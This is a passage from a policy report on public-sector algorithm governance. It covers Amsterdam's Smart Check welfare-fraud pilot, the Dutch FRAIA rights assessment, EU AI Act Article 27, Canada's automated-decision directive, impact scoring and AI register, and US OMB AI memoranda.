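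Chance may explain some of the gap between women and men. Suppose half of the 408 flags were mistaken and equal numbers of men and women applied. A gap of 22% would then mean that about 112 women and 92 men were wrongly flagged. If the model treated both sexes alike, a gap at least that large would turn up about one time in eight. The city concluded in its own evaluation that the bias analysis was inconclusive, according to openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research portal. Lighthouse Reports found a substantial gap by nationality, for which chance is a less convincing explanation.

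The sources also disagree about whether Smart Check was better than caseworkers at finding problem applications. The city's evaluation found that Smart Check selected applications more effectively and produced fewer false positives. Lighthouse Reports found that investigations mostly increased and the chance of finding a real problem barely changed.

A direct comparison would have settled this, but there may not have been one. Guo and Geiger describe a caseworker reviewing the same applications as the model. Lighthouse Reports says the pilot began in June and that the model fully replaced the old process, which left the city with nothing to compare it with. Both accounts could be right if the pilot began with a small parallel run, though neither describes two phases.

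The newsroom's figures also warrant caution. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so officials ran the journalists' tests and returned totals. The officials could not reproduce their original split between training and test files, and some results for the corrected model differed from the city's published ones by more than rounding would explain. Lighthouse Reports saw no sign that anyone had altered the numbers.

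### The clients' council and the case for trying

The Participation Council, a city advisory body of 15 welfare recipients and representatives of interest groups, had opposed the project before any of these results existed. City staff presented the plan in late 2021. In March 2022, after two more meetings, the council advised that the experiment "affects the fundamental rights of citizens and should be discontinued". It objected to particular variables, such as year of birth, and to the project's purpose, arguing that searching everyone's data was disproportionate because only around 3% of applications were fraudulent.

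The pilot's figures partly support that argument. If 3% of the 1,582 applications were fraudulent, that is about 47 applications. Even if Smart Check had caught them all, fewer than one in eight of the applications it flagged would have been fraudulent. The city would reply that it was also looking for honest mistakes, which can leave people with debts when officials discover them later. The two sides disagreed about whether to count those mistakes, and a better model would not have resolved that.

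Officials had a reasonable case too. Bodaar said the existing process "wrongly harassed people", and the city's own test had found it biased. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city wanted to see whether the idea worked and was not committed to continuing whatever the result. He doubted the council would ever have accepted Smart Check, because its members feared another scandal.

The council's members could point out that they bore the risk while the city gained most of the savings. De Zwart asked why the city did not build a model to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied for it. Later research suggests that the resistance went beyond one committee. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?*, which uses Smart Check as an example, reports that a hypothetical right of appeal only slightly increased benefit recipients' trust in AI in welfare decisions.

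### What stopped the project

Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, announced in late November 2023 that he was ending the pilot. He said the city could not meet a condition for continuing, which was to rule out unintended discrimination with certainty. The city council agreed on 17 April 2024. De Koning and others had wanted about 12 more months to refine the model. By then the city had spent roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

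Neither the approvals nor the completed assessments stopped Smart Check. The Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry contains claims, which the city published before the pilot, that the model treated groups more equally than staff did on almost all sensitive characteristics and was better at picking out applications. The entry now marks the algorithm as out of use, but after an update in September 2025 it still contained those claims and no pilot results.

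In response to the clients' council, the developers cut the number of variables and removed age. But the city rejected the council's main advice and started the pilot a year later.

The first bias test also changed the design by leading to the reweighting, and the live bias test gave the alderman his reason to stop. The tests affected these decisions because the model had to meet a set condition and an elected official would have to defend the result. Groot Wassink later told the city council that he would have struggled to justify a pilot that showed "enormous bias", a stronger description than his officials' "inconclusive". In early November, De Zwart had advised stopping, saying that the city had not shown enough need for the model to justify the risk of automating unequal treatment. His advice and the pilot results arrived so close together that nobody can say how much each contributed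 to the decision.

The condition itself was badly chosen. Çapkurt points out that no one can exclude bias with certainty, so the useful question is how much is acceptable. Amsterdam's audit office had urged the city to discuss a similar question. In the city's formal reply, *Bestuurlijke reactie op rekenkamerrapport Algoritmen* (Gemeente Amsterdam, October 2023), the executive promised to discuss with the council in the first half of 2024 how far it could exclude bias. It ended Smart Check before that discussion took place. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green Party council member, had learned of the project only in the month the pilot was due to start. She said the city had never debated, as a matter of policy, what counts as bias or when profiling is justified.

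The pilot showed that a correction can pass its test on old applications and fail on new ones, which is a good reason to run live trials before adoption. The city tried only one model, one threshold and one correction for a few months, so the pilot cannot show that a fair welfare model is impossible. A stronger trial would have assigned applications at random to the model or to a caseworker.

Stopping Smart Check left the process unfair, because Amsterdam went back to caseworkers who, by the city's own analysis, wrongly flagged women and Dutch people more often. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on the model, called this "a bit like no decision". Jiahao Chen, an ethical-AI consultant, asked why cities hold algorithms to a higher standard than staff, whose bias nobody had tried to correct systematically. The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but had postponed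 it several times by June 2025.

### Developments since

Amsterdam is not known to have revived the model. Bodaar told Guo and Geiger in 2025 that the city would no longer use AI to evaluate welfare applicants. In June 2026 Amnesty International called for a ban on risk-profiling algorithms across government and wanted agencies to stop using them without waiting for the law (van Trigt, 2026, *Amnesty International*).

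A ban would still leave agencies with the problem Amsterdam found among its caseworkers. In October 2026 Dutch media reported an internal analysis showing that the fraud unit of the national benefits agency UWV fined people with non-Dutch surnames more often and more harshly. The board had had the analysis since the previous December, according to *Minister seeks inquiry into benefit fines for non-Dutch surnames* (Gore-Langton, 2026). The social affairs minister, Hans Vijlbrief, called for a thorough investigation.

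## The Dutch fundamental rights assessment for algorithms

Amsterdam completed a fundamental rights assessment before it launched the Smart Check pilot, but the model still flagged some groups unfairly. The assessment is called the Fundamental Rights and Algorithms Impact Assessment (FRAIA), or Impact Assessment Mensenrechten en Algoritmes (IAMA) in Dutch. A team of officials works through its questions together and judges whether an algorithm's benefits justify its effects on rights that a constitution or treaty guarantees, such as equal treatment and privacy.

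### Why the government wanted it

Dutch agencies had two serious failures before FRAIA appeared in 2021. One was SyRI (System Risk Indication), a national system that combined records from several agencies to pick out people who might be committing fraud. The agencies used it in poor neighbourhoods and kept its risk model secret. In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled it unlawful under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life (Galdón-Clavell, 2026, *Applied and Filtered*). The court found that the law behind SyRI did not fairly balance catching fraud against intruding on people's lives, partly because no outsider could check how the system worked.

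The childcare benefits scandal did far more damage. Tax officials treated small mistakes, such as a missing signature, as grounds for demanding back a whole year's benefit, sometimes tens of thousands of euros. Their risk model counted non-Dutch nationality as a risk factor. In December 2020 a parliamentary inquiry concluded that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law.

The interior ministry commissioned FRAIA from Utrecht University, where the legal scholar Janneke Gerards wrote it with Mirko Tobias Schäfer, Iris Muis and Arthur Vankan.

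### The four parts

The Ministry of the Interior and Kingdom Relations' *Impact Assessment Fundamental rights and algorithms* (2022, English edition) starts with the agency's reasons for wanting an algorithm. The assessment team describes the problem, the goals, the legal basis and the public values that the algorithm might help or harm. The goals have to be specific because the team later measures the algorithm against them. For example, "protection of national security" is too vague, but analysing signs of terrorism risk at particular locations is specific enough.

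The next part covers the data and the model, including bias and accuracy. The third covers use, including what staff do with the output, how the agency informs the public and who monitors the system. The last is the rights test, which has only seven of the 57 questions in the original version.

The ministry published a shorter version of FRAIA in February 2026, along with separate guidance. *Impact Assessment Mensenrechten en Algoritmes* (Gerards, Muis and colleagues, 2026) recommends that a group of four to seven people, including a project leader, a data scientist and a lawyer, carry out the assessment. The group ends by advising whether to use the algorithm and on what conditions, and the responsible official or politician decides whether to accept the remaining risks. FRAIA produces no score, unlike Canada's questionnaire.

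### A benefit-fraud model in the rights test

The team goes through the seven steps of the rights test separately for each right. For example, the fraud model from the first section flags 350 of 2,000 claims, 170 of them wrongly. Suppose the benefit office suspends payment on every flagged claim until an investigator has finished.

The team begins by listing the rights at stake. In the guidance, *Toelichtingsdocument Impact Assessment Mensenrechten en Algoritmes* (2026), Gerards, Muis and colleagues write that algorithms almost always affect equal treatment, data protection and procedural rights, such as the right to contest a decision. They suggest choosing one or two more that fit the policy area. The right to property belongs on the list here because the office would be withholding money that many claimants are entitled to.

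A lawyer then checks whether a specific law already settles the matter. The EU's data protection law largely does so for personal data, so the team can apply that law and skip the remaining steps for that right, but it still has to complete them for the right to property.

Next, the team rates how seriously the algorithm affects the right, using red for serious, yellow for medium and green for light. The closer the harm comes to the core of the right, the stronger the justification has to be. Suspending a poor household's income should be rated red. The team then restates the goal, which here is to find irregular claims.

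The fifth step is to judge whether the algorithm is suitable for that goal. If the office picked 350 claims at random, it would find about 53 irregular ones. The model finds 180, so it clearly helps. But according to the ministry's instructions, a large number of false positives can be reason enough to abandon an algorithm, especially when the rating is red.

This proposal fails the sixth step, necessity, because the office could reach the same goal with less harm by continuing to pay people while it investigates, or by phoning them first.

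The last step, proportionality, weighs the remaining harm against the goal. Catching 180 irregular claims, some of them innocent mistakes, would hardly justify cutting off 170 honest households. As with the grids in *AI Mismatches*, the same model could pass if payments continued, because the rating might then drop to yellow.

The team would then repeat the steps for equal treatment. The model flags 20% of group A and 15% of group B. If group A consists mostly of people with a migration background, this difference may be indirect discrimination, which is lawful only with a good justification. The office and its critics could defend different measures of fairness, and FRAIA does not specify which one to use.

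The test makes an office consider alternatives that measuring accuracy would never reveal. Its weak point is the colour rating, which determines how strict the later steps are. The ministry acknowledges in its instructions that no colour is objectively right, so a team that wants its project to go ahead can choose yellow.

### Fifteen trials

*FRAIA in action* (Straatman, Muis and colleagues, 2024) reviews 15 trials that the ministry commissioned, which ran mostly in 2023. The organisers first invited only municipalities, but too few applied. Seven municipalities ran eight of the trials, two provinces ran one each, and four took place in national bodies, including the tax administration and the military police. The remaining trial, at the non-profit Open State Foundation, was unfinished when the review came out.

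Between three and 20 people attended each session. They included project leaders, data scientists, lawyers, privacy officers and outside developers, and at least one trial included a member of the public. The standard format took five hours, usually spread over two or three days. This was enough time in many trials but too short in several others, where participants could discuss data quality only in general terms.

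Participants who had been sceptical were positive afterwards, and many said they understood fundamental rights better. They also found the process slow and some questions irrelevant or unclear. In some trials, the discussion exposed ethical problems serious enough for the team to take the case back to the people responsible.

Straatman and colleagues don't name any project that stopped or changed its data, model or procedures. There was often little left to change, since almost all the organisations assessed an algorithm they had already built or were already using. The reviewers would probably also have missed any later design change, because they collected feedback soon after the sessions and Utrecht normally did not see the completed documents. On the four-level scale, the trials show that agencies can do the paperwork and that participants value the conversation.

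The reviewers were not independent. Muis co-wrote both FRAIA and the review, and Utrecht supervised eight of the trials and runs a course on the assessment. The other reviewers worked for the Rijks ICT Gilde, a technology unit of the ministry that had commissioned FRAIA and wanted to promote it. The later journal article *Responsible AI innovation in the public sector* (Muis, Straatman and Kamphorst, 2025) shares two authors with the review. Straatman and colleagues acknowledge that volunteers were likely to be enthusiastic and less likely to bring a controversial algorithm.

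### What ten completed assessments contained

Blijden, Smeets and van der Reijt (2026), of the consultancy Hooghiemstra & Partners, graded 570 answers in ten assessments completed with the original version. The ministry paid for the study but did not see the assessments. It had invited dozens of organisations to submit them, but only five did, so the sample is probably better than average.

| Part | Fully answered | Adequate | Incomplete |
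|---|---|---|---|
| Why the agency wants the algorithm | 54% | 14% | 27% |
| Data and model | 37% | 18% | 39% |
| Use | 57% | 19% | 18% |
| Fundamental rights | 46% | 11% | 35% |

Four of the assessments were high quality. The other six had many gaps and often gave a few keywords instead of an argument. Blijden and colleagues checked only whether an answer addressed the question and gave reasons, so even a full answer could be factually wrong.

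Teams left the necessity step incomplete more often than any other, usually because they had not looked at alternatives. Some justified suitability only by calling the algorithm better than the old method, without showing that it achieved its goal. Three of the ten never made clear what problem the algorithm was supposed to solve, which makes any judgment of necessity nearly meaningless. When asked about effects on citizens, teams tended to describe effects on their own organisation.

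The organisations blamed a lack of expertise. Most had no human rights lawyer, and only one could afford to hire a specialist. Their privacy assessments were consistently better. Agencies have years of practice with privacy assessments, which the law requires in many cases and the regulator publishes guidance on. Privacy professionals interviewed for *The State of the Practice in Privacy Impact Assessments* (2026) also found risks to human rights hard to measure, and one worried that assessing them would intrude on another team's work.

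Completing an assessment took anywhere from a week to 18 months. All five organisations told Blijden and colleagues that FRAIA had started an ethical discussion they had barely had before, if at all. This is plausible, and a good discussion can still produce a thin document. But the organisations were unsure how the results should affect their decisions. The researchers' interview questions included whether an assessment had ever led an organisation to conclude that it couldn't use an algorithm, but they did not publish the answers, which would have been the most useful evidence on whether FRAIA changes anything.

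The 2026 version responds to some of these problems with fewer overlapping questions, space for follow-up actions and a question about how to withdraw the algorithm later. Under the guidance, teams should also include problems that existed before the algorithm, which in Amsterdam would have meant the caseworkers' own bias. There is no known evaluation of the new version.

### Voluntary use and unpublished results

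Dutch law does not require agencies to use FRAIA. In 2022 the lower house of parliament asked the government to make it compulsory before agencies use algorithms to evaluate people or make decisions about them. A second motion in 2023 asked for the requirement to cover all high-risk algorithms in central government. Ministries had already agreed in 2022 to assess the human rights effects of new high-risk AI systems, using FRAIA or something similar. That agreement does not cover municipalities, which run most welfare services. In December 2025 the government was still exploring how to make an assessment more binding for certain types of algorithm.

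There is no known count of completed or published assessments. The government promised the Senate in 2023 that agencies would publish them, but Blijden and colleagues found organisations very reluctant to share theirs, partly because some contain confidential information. The researchers could study ten only by promising anonymity. According to a letter to the Tweede Kamer (2025), the lower house, ministries agreed to list at least all their high-risk AI systems in the national Algorithm Register by the end of 2025. Citizens can learn from the register that a system exists, but they need the assessment to see how officials justified it.

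In another letter to the Tweede Kamer (2025), the government credited the register, FRAIA and the wider Algorithm Framework, its collection of rules and tools for agencies, with raising awareness. The central government's audit service has since studied how agencies apply the framework and the register. Digital Government, the government's information site, announced the audit service's reports in October 2026. In July 2026, the site announced a Dutch technical agreement on testing profiling algorithms for bias. The agreement may help with the questions on bias, which teams in the ten assessments had interpreted in very different ways.

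### Article 27 of the EU AI Act

Article 27 of the EU's AI Act will require some deployers, the organisations that use AI systems in their work, to complete a rights assessment before they first use a high-risk system. *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (2025) lists these deployers as public bodies, private operators of public services, and all deployers of certain kinds of system, including credit scoring. High-risk systems include AI used to decide who qualifies for public benefits.

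The deployer has to describe how, when and how often it will use the system, which groups the system is likely to affect, and the specific risks of harm to them. It must also explain how humans will oversee the system and what the deployer will do if harm occurs, including how people can complain.

None of these items covers whether the system is necessary or its harm proportionate. *Foundations for Risk Assessment* concludes that Article 27 covers the impact on rights only indirectly. The benefit office in the example could satisfy Article 27 by describing the 170 wrongly flagged claimants and its complaints procedure, without considering whether to phone people first. Proportionality would still apply under European human rights law, but a claimant might have to go to court to raise it. FRAIA is more demanding on necessity and proportionality. It also covers simple rule-based algorithms,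 many of which fall outside the AI Act.

Unlike FRAIA, Article 27 requires deployers to send their results to a market surveillance authority, the regulator that enforces the Act. In Bovens's terms, this gives the assessment a forum that can ask questions. The European Commission's AI Office is preparing a template for these assessments. *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (Mantelero, 2024) proposes another model and argues that it would also suit systems outside Article 27. According to Digital Government's *IAMA updated to reflect practice and regulations* (2026), the 2026 version of FRAIA marks the questions that correspond to Article 27, so Dutch agencies can use one assessment for both.

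The duty was to start in August 2026, but in May the EU agreed a simplification package that moved the deadline for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, according to Galdón-Clavell, who cites the European Commission.

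## Canada's impact assessment and public AI register

Since April 2020, Canada's federal departments have had to assess new automated decision systems and publish the results, whereas Dutch agencies can still choose whether to complete FRAIA. Canada's assessment produces a score that determines which safeguards a department must put in place.

### From the AI Now proposal to a federal directive

In April 2018 Dillon Reisman and colleagues at the AI Now Institute, a research centre then based at New York University, proposed "algorithmic impact assessments" for public agencies. They drew partly on environmental law, which in many countries makes developers study the effects of a dam or road before building it. Under their proposal, an agency would tell the public which automated systems it used or planned to buy, and assess each one for bias and other harms. It would also invite public comments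 and let outside researchers check the systems. People could then challenge an agency that assessed a system badly or failed to fix the harms it found.

Canada was already writing its own rules when AI Now made its proposal. According to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*, officials began drafting the Directive on Automated Decision-Making in October 2017, consulted widely in 2018 and launched it in March 2019. That timeline does not mention AI Now, so it is unclear how much the proposal influenced the directive.

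The two have a lot in common, including assessment before use and publication of the results. But the Canadian process has no public comment stage and gives outside researchers no right to inspect a system. The government keeps the right to test a supplier's software and may choose to let outsiders audit it.

The directive covers any technology that assists or replaces an official's judgment in decisions affecting a client's legal rights, privileges or interests. This includes simple rules as well as machine learning, but usually not a chatbot that helps staff find documents. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, systems from before April 2020 are exempt until a department significantly modifies them. The Secretariat sets management rules for federal departments and oversees their compliance with the directive.

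The directive is weaker than a statute. In *Directive*, a French-language law article, Mabkhout argues that instruments of this kind guide officials' discretion but are not truly legally binding. A department that ignores the directive may have to answer to the Treasury Board, a committee of cabinet ministers, but a rejected visa applicant would probably struggle to enforce it in court.

### The questionnaire and the score

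The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's official guide, *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, describes 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, the steps a department has taken to reduce that risk. Each answer earns points.

| Risk area | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Project, including the reasons for automation | 10 | 22 |
| System, including who built it | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm, including whether it can explain its output | 9 | 15 |
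| Type of decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact on rights, health, income and the environment | 20 | 52 |
| Data, including personal information | 16 | 55 |
| Total | 65 | 169 |

The mitigation questions are worth up to 77 points: 10 for consultation and 67 for measures such as data quality checks, audit trails and a way for clients to challenge decisions.

The risk points add up to the raw impact score. If the department has earned at least 80% of the mitigation points (62 or more), the tool deducts 15% from the raw score. It then expresses the result as a percentage of 169. Up to 25% is Level I (little or no impact), 26–50% is Level II (moderate), 51–75% is Level III (high) and above 75% is Level IV (very high).

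The questions on the decision and its impact are worth at most 60 points, or 36% of the total. A project with the worst possible answers to all 21 of them, and no points elsewhere, would be only at Level II. In practice, a system with such severe effects would almost certainly use personal data and score higher, but even with the maximum score for data it would reach only 68%, which is Level III.

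A more practical problem is the instruction to choose the lowest-scoring option when the answer to a question is unknown. This is cautious for mitigation questions, since a department gets no credit for safeguards it cannot confirm. But on risk questions, a team that has never studied how its system affects disabled people could get a lower risk score than one that has studied this and found a problem.

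### Duties at each level

A department completes the questionnaire at the start of the design phase and again before launch, and publishes the second version. The table lists the main duties in the 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*.

| Duty | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing for bias | Required | Required | Required | Required |
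| Peer review | None | One expert | One expert | Two experts |
| Notice to clients | None | Plain-language notice | Notice and a published description | Notice and a published description |
| Final decision | System may decide | System may decide | A human | A human |
| Staff training | None | Documentation | Courses | Recurring courses, with proof of completion |
| Approval to operate | None | None | Head of the department | Treasury Board |

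From Level II upwards, the department must also carry out a Gender-based Analysis Plus, which examines how the system affects people of different genders, ages, ethnic backgrounds and other characteristics. At Level I, a general published explanation of decisions is enough, but at higher levels clients who are refused a benefit or service must receive an explanation of their own case.

The directive requires departments to test both the data and the model for bias, but it does not name a fairness measure or set a limit on bias, so a department could report only the measure on which its system does best. The peer review could catch this, depending on the reviewer. Departments may use a university researcher or another government's expert, or hire a contractor. They can skip the review if they publish the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal.

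The government amended the directive again in June 2025, saying it had strengthened testing, monitoring and the accountability of senior officials. Peer review and human involvement still vary with the impact level. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat had proposed in *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) to require notice and training at every impact level and to ask reviewers to examine the assessment as well as the system. It also proposed deleting the section on the consequences of non-compliance, though the government has a separate policy on that.

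### How mitigation can lower the level

A strong mitigation score can lower a system's level and remove some of these duties. For example, if a department's benefit-fraud model has a raw impact score of 90, its level depends on a single mitigation point.

| | 61 mitigation points | 62 mitigation points |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the 77 available | 79.2% | 80.5% |
| Deduction | None | 13.5 |
| Current score | 90 | 76.5 |
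| Share of 169 | 53.3% | 45.3% |
| Impact level | III | II |

With 62 points, the department no longer has to have a human make the final decision, provide training courses for staff or get approval from its head. The deduction moves a project from Level III to Level II if its raw score is between about 87 and 99, and can move one from Level IV to Level III if its raw score is between about 129 and 149.

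The deduction rewards departments for adding safeguards early, when changes are easy to make. A model with good data and an easy appeal route is less dangerous than one without them. But Level III calls for a human decision mainly because of how much the client could lose, and careful data checks do not change that. A department could earn 62 points without any outside consultation, since the consultation questions are worth only ten.

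After carrying out the safeguards that a level requires, a department would have to complete a new assessment to lower the level. The new assessment could count those safeguards towards the 80% threshold.

Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC), the federal immigration department, published an assessment with a raw impact score of 52 and a mitigation score of 35, which put the system at Level II with no deduction (IRCC, 2023). An earlier version of the tool had maximums of 126 for risk and 46 for mitigation. If IRCC used that version, its mitigation score was two points too low for the deduction, but the system would have been at Level II either way.

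The other example is a model used to find old employment-insurance files where a recalculation would change nothing, so that staff can skip them. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* give it a raw score of 30 and place it at Level I, which requires no peer review or notice. Officers will recalculate a file if the client asks, but a client whose file was wrongly skipped may be owed money and, without a notice, has little reason to ask.

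### How many assessments departments have published

The best-known figure on compliance comes from the Tracking Automated Government (TAG) Register, which researchers at Western University in Ontario compile. The register lists 303 AI applications, according to The Conversation's *The federal government's proposed AI legislation misses the mark on protecting Canadians*. Das and colleagues write that only 4% of them had a publicly available government assessment.

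Four per cent of 303 tools is about 12. CTV News' *Federal government used AI in hundreds of initiatives, new research database shows* reported that the government's list contained 18 assessments in April 2024, which would be about 6% of 303. The counts could differ because some assessments cover tools the researchers had not listed.

Neither percentage measures compliance, because many of the 303 tools would not need an assessment. They are either too old or do not help make decisions about clients. Measuring compliance would require the number of systems the directive covers, which the government has not published.

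*AI Governance on the Ground* (Kaye, 2024) gives the newest known total, 22 assessments as of August 2024, nearly half of them from IRCC. Departments have published more since then, including one on study permit extensions that IRCC released in November 2025 (Government of Canada, *Open Government Portal*).

Even IRCC, which has published the most, did not always follow the intended order. In January 2022, it published its assessment of a tool that sorts visitor-visa applications, according to IRCC's *CIMM* (2023), a reply to a parliamentary question. The accompanying peer review dated from 2018, before the directive existed. IRCC acknowledges on its *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* page that this review does not cover everything the directive asks for.

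### Whether assessments changed any system

No Canadian department is known to have altered or dropped a system because of its assessment, but this is weak evidence that it never happens. A department completes its first assessment during design and only has to publish the final one, so the public would not see a feature that officials removed in between. Researchers could look for such changes by comparing the two versions.

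Two Secretariat officials, Benoit Deshaies and Dawn Hall, told Kaye that the assessments had improved since 2019. They said early ones often came from IT staff who knew little about law or human rights, and that departments do better when they include specialists in those areas. This is plausible, but both officials help run the programme. Departments do not have to work with the Secretariat's team, so the answers are largely self-assessed.

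The clearest effect is that outsiders know more about the tools. William Tao, an immigration lawyer in British Columbia, had asked for IRCC's analyses of its tools by gender and other characteristics and rarely got them. IRCC then published one alongside its assessment of a tool for Canada's youth work programme. Tao and others learned from it that travel history, medical requests and country of origin affected how the tool categorised applicants. A lawyer could use this to question a decision, which makes the assessment more useful for accountability than an unpublished one. As far as anyone has reported, the assessment did not change how the tool sorts people.

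The government's reviews of the directive have mainly changed its text. They were originally planned for every six months and now take place every two years. In 2022 officials consulted more than 30 groups for the third review. According to Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Phase 1 of Stakeholder Engagement on the 3rd Review of the DADM*, participants asked for a public register, stronger oversight and an examination of whether the existing requirements worked. The 2023 amendments that followed expanded the directive's scope and added measures on bias testing, explanation and peer review. The government is not known to have published an evaluation of the requirements' effects.

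Officials came closer to addressing that gap in the fourth review, when they proposed that departments record client complaints and every case in which staff override a system, then use the records to correct problems. The Secretariat would publish an annual summary of departments' reports. The override records could show whether the human decisions required at Level III ever depart from the system's recommendations.

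### The public register of 409 systems

The government published its first AI Register on 28 November 2025. The announcement, Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government* (2025), stressed productivity and value for money as well as public information. Officials assembled the register from existing material, including impact assessments, answers to parliamentary questions and access-to-information requests. They described it as a basic version for gathering feedback and promised to replace it with a regularly updated one.

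Das and colleagues studied all 409 entries using the nine dimensions of ADMAPS, which team member Shion Guha helped to create. They counted the answers in fields such as developer and status. Das labelled the written descriptions by dimension, and the team discussed the labels and settled disagreements. They did not calculate how often separate coders would have agreed. All of their evidence comes from what departments wrote.

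| Feature of the entry | Share of the 409 systems |
|---|---|
| Government employees are the main users | 86.3% |
| Uses personal information | 21.4% |
| Does not specify its data practices | 24.4% |
| Department built it | 43.3% |
| Outside vendor built it | 38.1% |
| In development | 44% |
| In production | 39% |

Microsoft supplied 46 of the systems. Only 42 of more than 200 federal departments and agencies appear in the register, though some of the others may have nothing to report.

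Das and colleagues write in their summary that 86% of the systems are "deployed internally for efficiency", which overstates what they found. The 86% is the share of systems intended for government employees, and many of the systems were still in development. Tools for employees can also have serious effects on the public. Border officers use one called Fuzzy Search, or SSAName3, to flag high-risk travellers and goods. It draws on 28 banks of personal information, more than any other system in the register.

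The entry for Fuzzy Search has almost no information about what officers do with a flag. A traveller would want to know whether officers treat it as advice or whether it triggers a mandatory check. Across the register, entries rarely explain how departments train staff to interpret a system's output or recognise its mistakes. Some entries describe a tool as a pilot, which implies that its performance is uncertain. Others describe identity document checks or anomaly searches as reliable, although such systems make errors. Many do not mention uncertainty at all.

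Das and colleagues interpret these gaps as a sign that the register presents AI as a dependable tool and hides the human work around it. A simpler explanation for much of this is that departments weren't asked for the missing information. The register has fields for a system's name, purpose, users, developer, data and results, but none for training, error rates or human review. ADMAPS covers exactly those subjects, so the researchers were almost bound to find gaps. They also did not count how many entries omitted each subject, so nobody can use their results to check whether a later version of the register has improved.

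The gaps in the register matter to the people affected, whatever caused them. Das and colleagues found few completed impact assessments in the entries, although some would have answered questions the entries left open. Scassa, in *Canada's proposed AI Register*, recommends linking each entry to its assessment where one exists. If each entry also stated whether the directive applies, anyone could count the required assessments that are missing.

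The most striking apparent omission from the register is Chinook, a tool that IRCC officers use to process applications for visitor visas, study permits and work permits. Lawyers and researchers have raised concerns about it for years, but it does not appear in the register under that name. Das and colleagues could not tell whether IRCC had left it out or described it differently.

Chinook may be absent from the register because of how AI is defined. IRCC has maintained that Chinook, which grew out of a spreadsheet that displays many applications at once, contains no AI and makes no decisions, so a register of AI systems could leave it out without breaking its own rules. But the directive covers any technology that assists an official's judgment, whether or not it uses AI, so Chinook could fall under it. It may still be exempt because IRCC started using it in 2018, before the April 2020 cut-off.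 An applicant whose file passes through Chinook could therefore find neither a register entry nor an assessment, even if IRCC had followed both sets of rules.

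## United States federal rules and AI inventories

US federal agencies have listed their AI systems for several years, and during that time the White House rewrote the rules on which systems need safeguards. Researchers can compare editions of these lists to see how an entry changed. This isn't yet possible in Canada, which has published its AI register only once.

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets management rules for federal agencies, issued *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a memorandum known as M-24-10, under President Biden. In April 2025, under President Trump, OMB replaced it with M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). Both cover almost all executive agencies but exclude national security systems, and both require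 agencies to stop using a high-stakes system that lacks the required safeguards. By its own terms, M-25-21 creates no rights for the public, so anyone harmed by a system has to rely on other laws.

### Which uses count as high-stakes

M-24-10 had two classes of AI. "Rights-impacting" AI affects a particular person's or organisation's civil rights, equal opportunities or access to essential services. "Safety-impacting" AI could endanger people, the environment or critical infrastructure. M-25-21 merges them into one class, "high-impact". Under both memoranda, the main test is whether the AI's output is "a principal basis" for a decision with significant effects.

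Each memorandum also lists uses that agencies must presume to be high-stakes, including risk scores in policing and immigration, medical diagnosis, hiring, and decisions about benefits. Both lists include detecting fraud against government services, so they would cover the fraud model from the first section if a federal agency ran it.

OMB narrowed the presumption in 2025. Under M-24-10, it applied to any AI that would "control or significantly influence" a listed decision. It now applies only if the output is a principal basis for the decision, so an agency can argue that a tool is not covered because it only informs staff. But OMB also says that a use can be high-impact whether or not a person oversees it.

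The list no longer includes some uses, such as choosing whom to audit financially, detecting people's emotions, and assessing risk in child-protection cases, as Allegheny's tool does. Any of these could still meet the general definition, but the agency no longer has to presume that they do.

### What agencies must do

M-24-10 required nine practices for all high-stakes AI and six more for rights-impacting AI. M-25-21 requires seven, though some combine several of the old ones.

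| | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Impact assessment | Required, and the benefits must meaningfully outweigh the risks | Required, and an official signs to accept the risk |
| Testing before use | Required | Required |
| Independent review | A separate practice | Part of the impact assessment |
| Monitoring, staff training and human oversight | Required | Required |
| Performance gaps between groups | Agencies test for them and reduce harmful ones | No separate test |
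| Notice to people who receive an adverse decision | Required | Not required |
| Choice of a human alternative | Where practicable, but not for fraud detection | Only in pilots, when possible |
| Human review and appeal | Where practicable | When appropriate |
| Public involvement | Consultation with affected communities | A way to submit feedback, where appropriate |
| Pilots | No general exemption | Exempt if small, short and certified by the agency's chief AI officer |
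| Deadline | 1 December 2024 | 3 April 2026 |

The rules on fairness changed most. M-24-10 required agencies to check for "significant disparities" in performance between demographic groups, and OMB gave accuracy and precision as examples of performance measures. For the fraud model in the first section, precision is 60% in group A and 40% in group B, a gap that is hard to dismiss. But accuracy, the share of all claims that the model sorts correctly, is 84% in group A and 87% in group B. OMB set no threshold and did not say which measure agencies should rely on, so an agency could have cited the small gap in accuracy and taken no further action.

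M-25-21 lets agencies skip comparing results across demographic groups. The impact assessment must cover potential effects on civil rights, any plans to reduce harms "such as unlawful discrimination", and any data on legally protected groups. Agencies no longer have to check whether other variables stand in for race or sex. OMB also removed "equity" from its definition of AI risk. In 2024 it warned about outputs that "have a discriminatory effect", and in 2025 about outputs that discriminate "on the basis of a protected characteristic". A model that never uses race but flags one racial group far more often fits the earlier wording better. Civil rights law still applies, but an agency that doesn't compare groups may never find out about a possible violation.

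The rules on waivers barely changed. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice for a particular system after finding in writing that the practice would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. The agency must tell OMB within 30 days and publish a summary. M-24-10 also let agencies ask OMB for an extension of up to a year.

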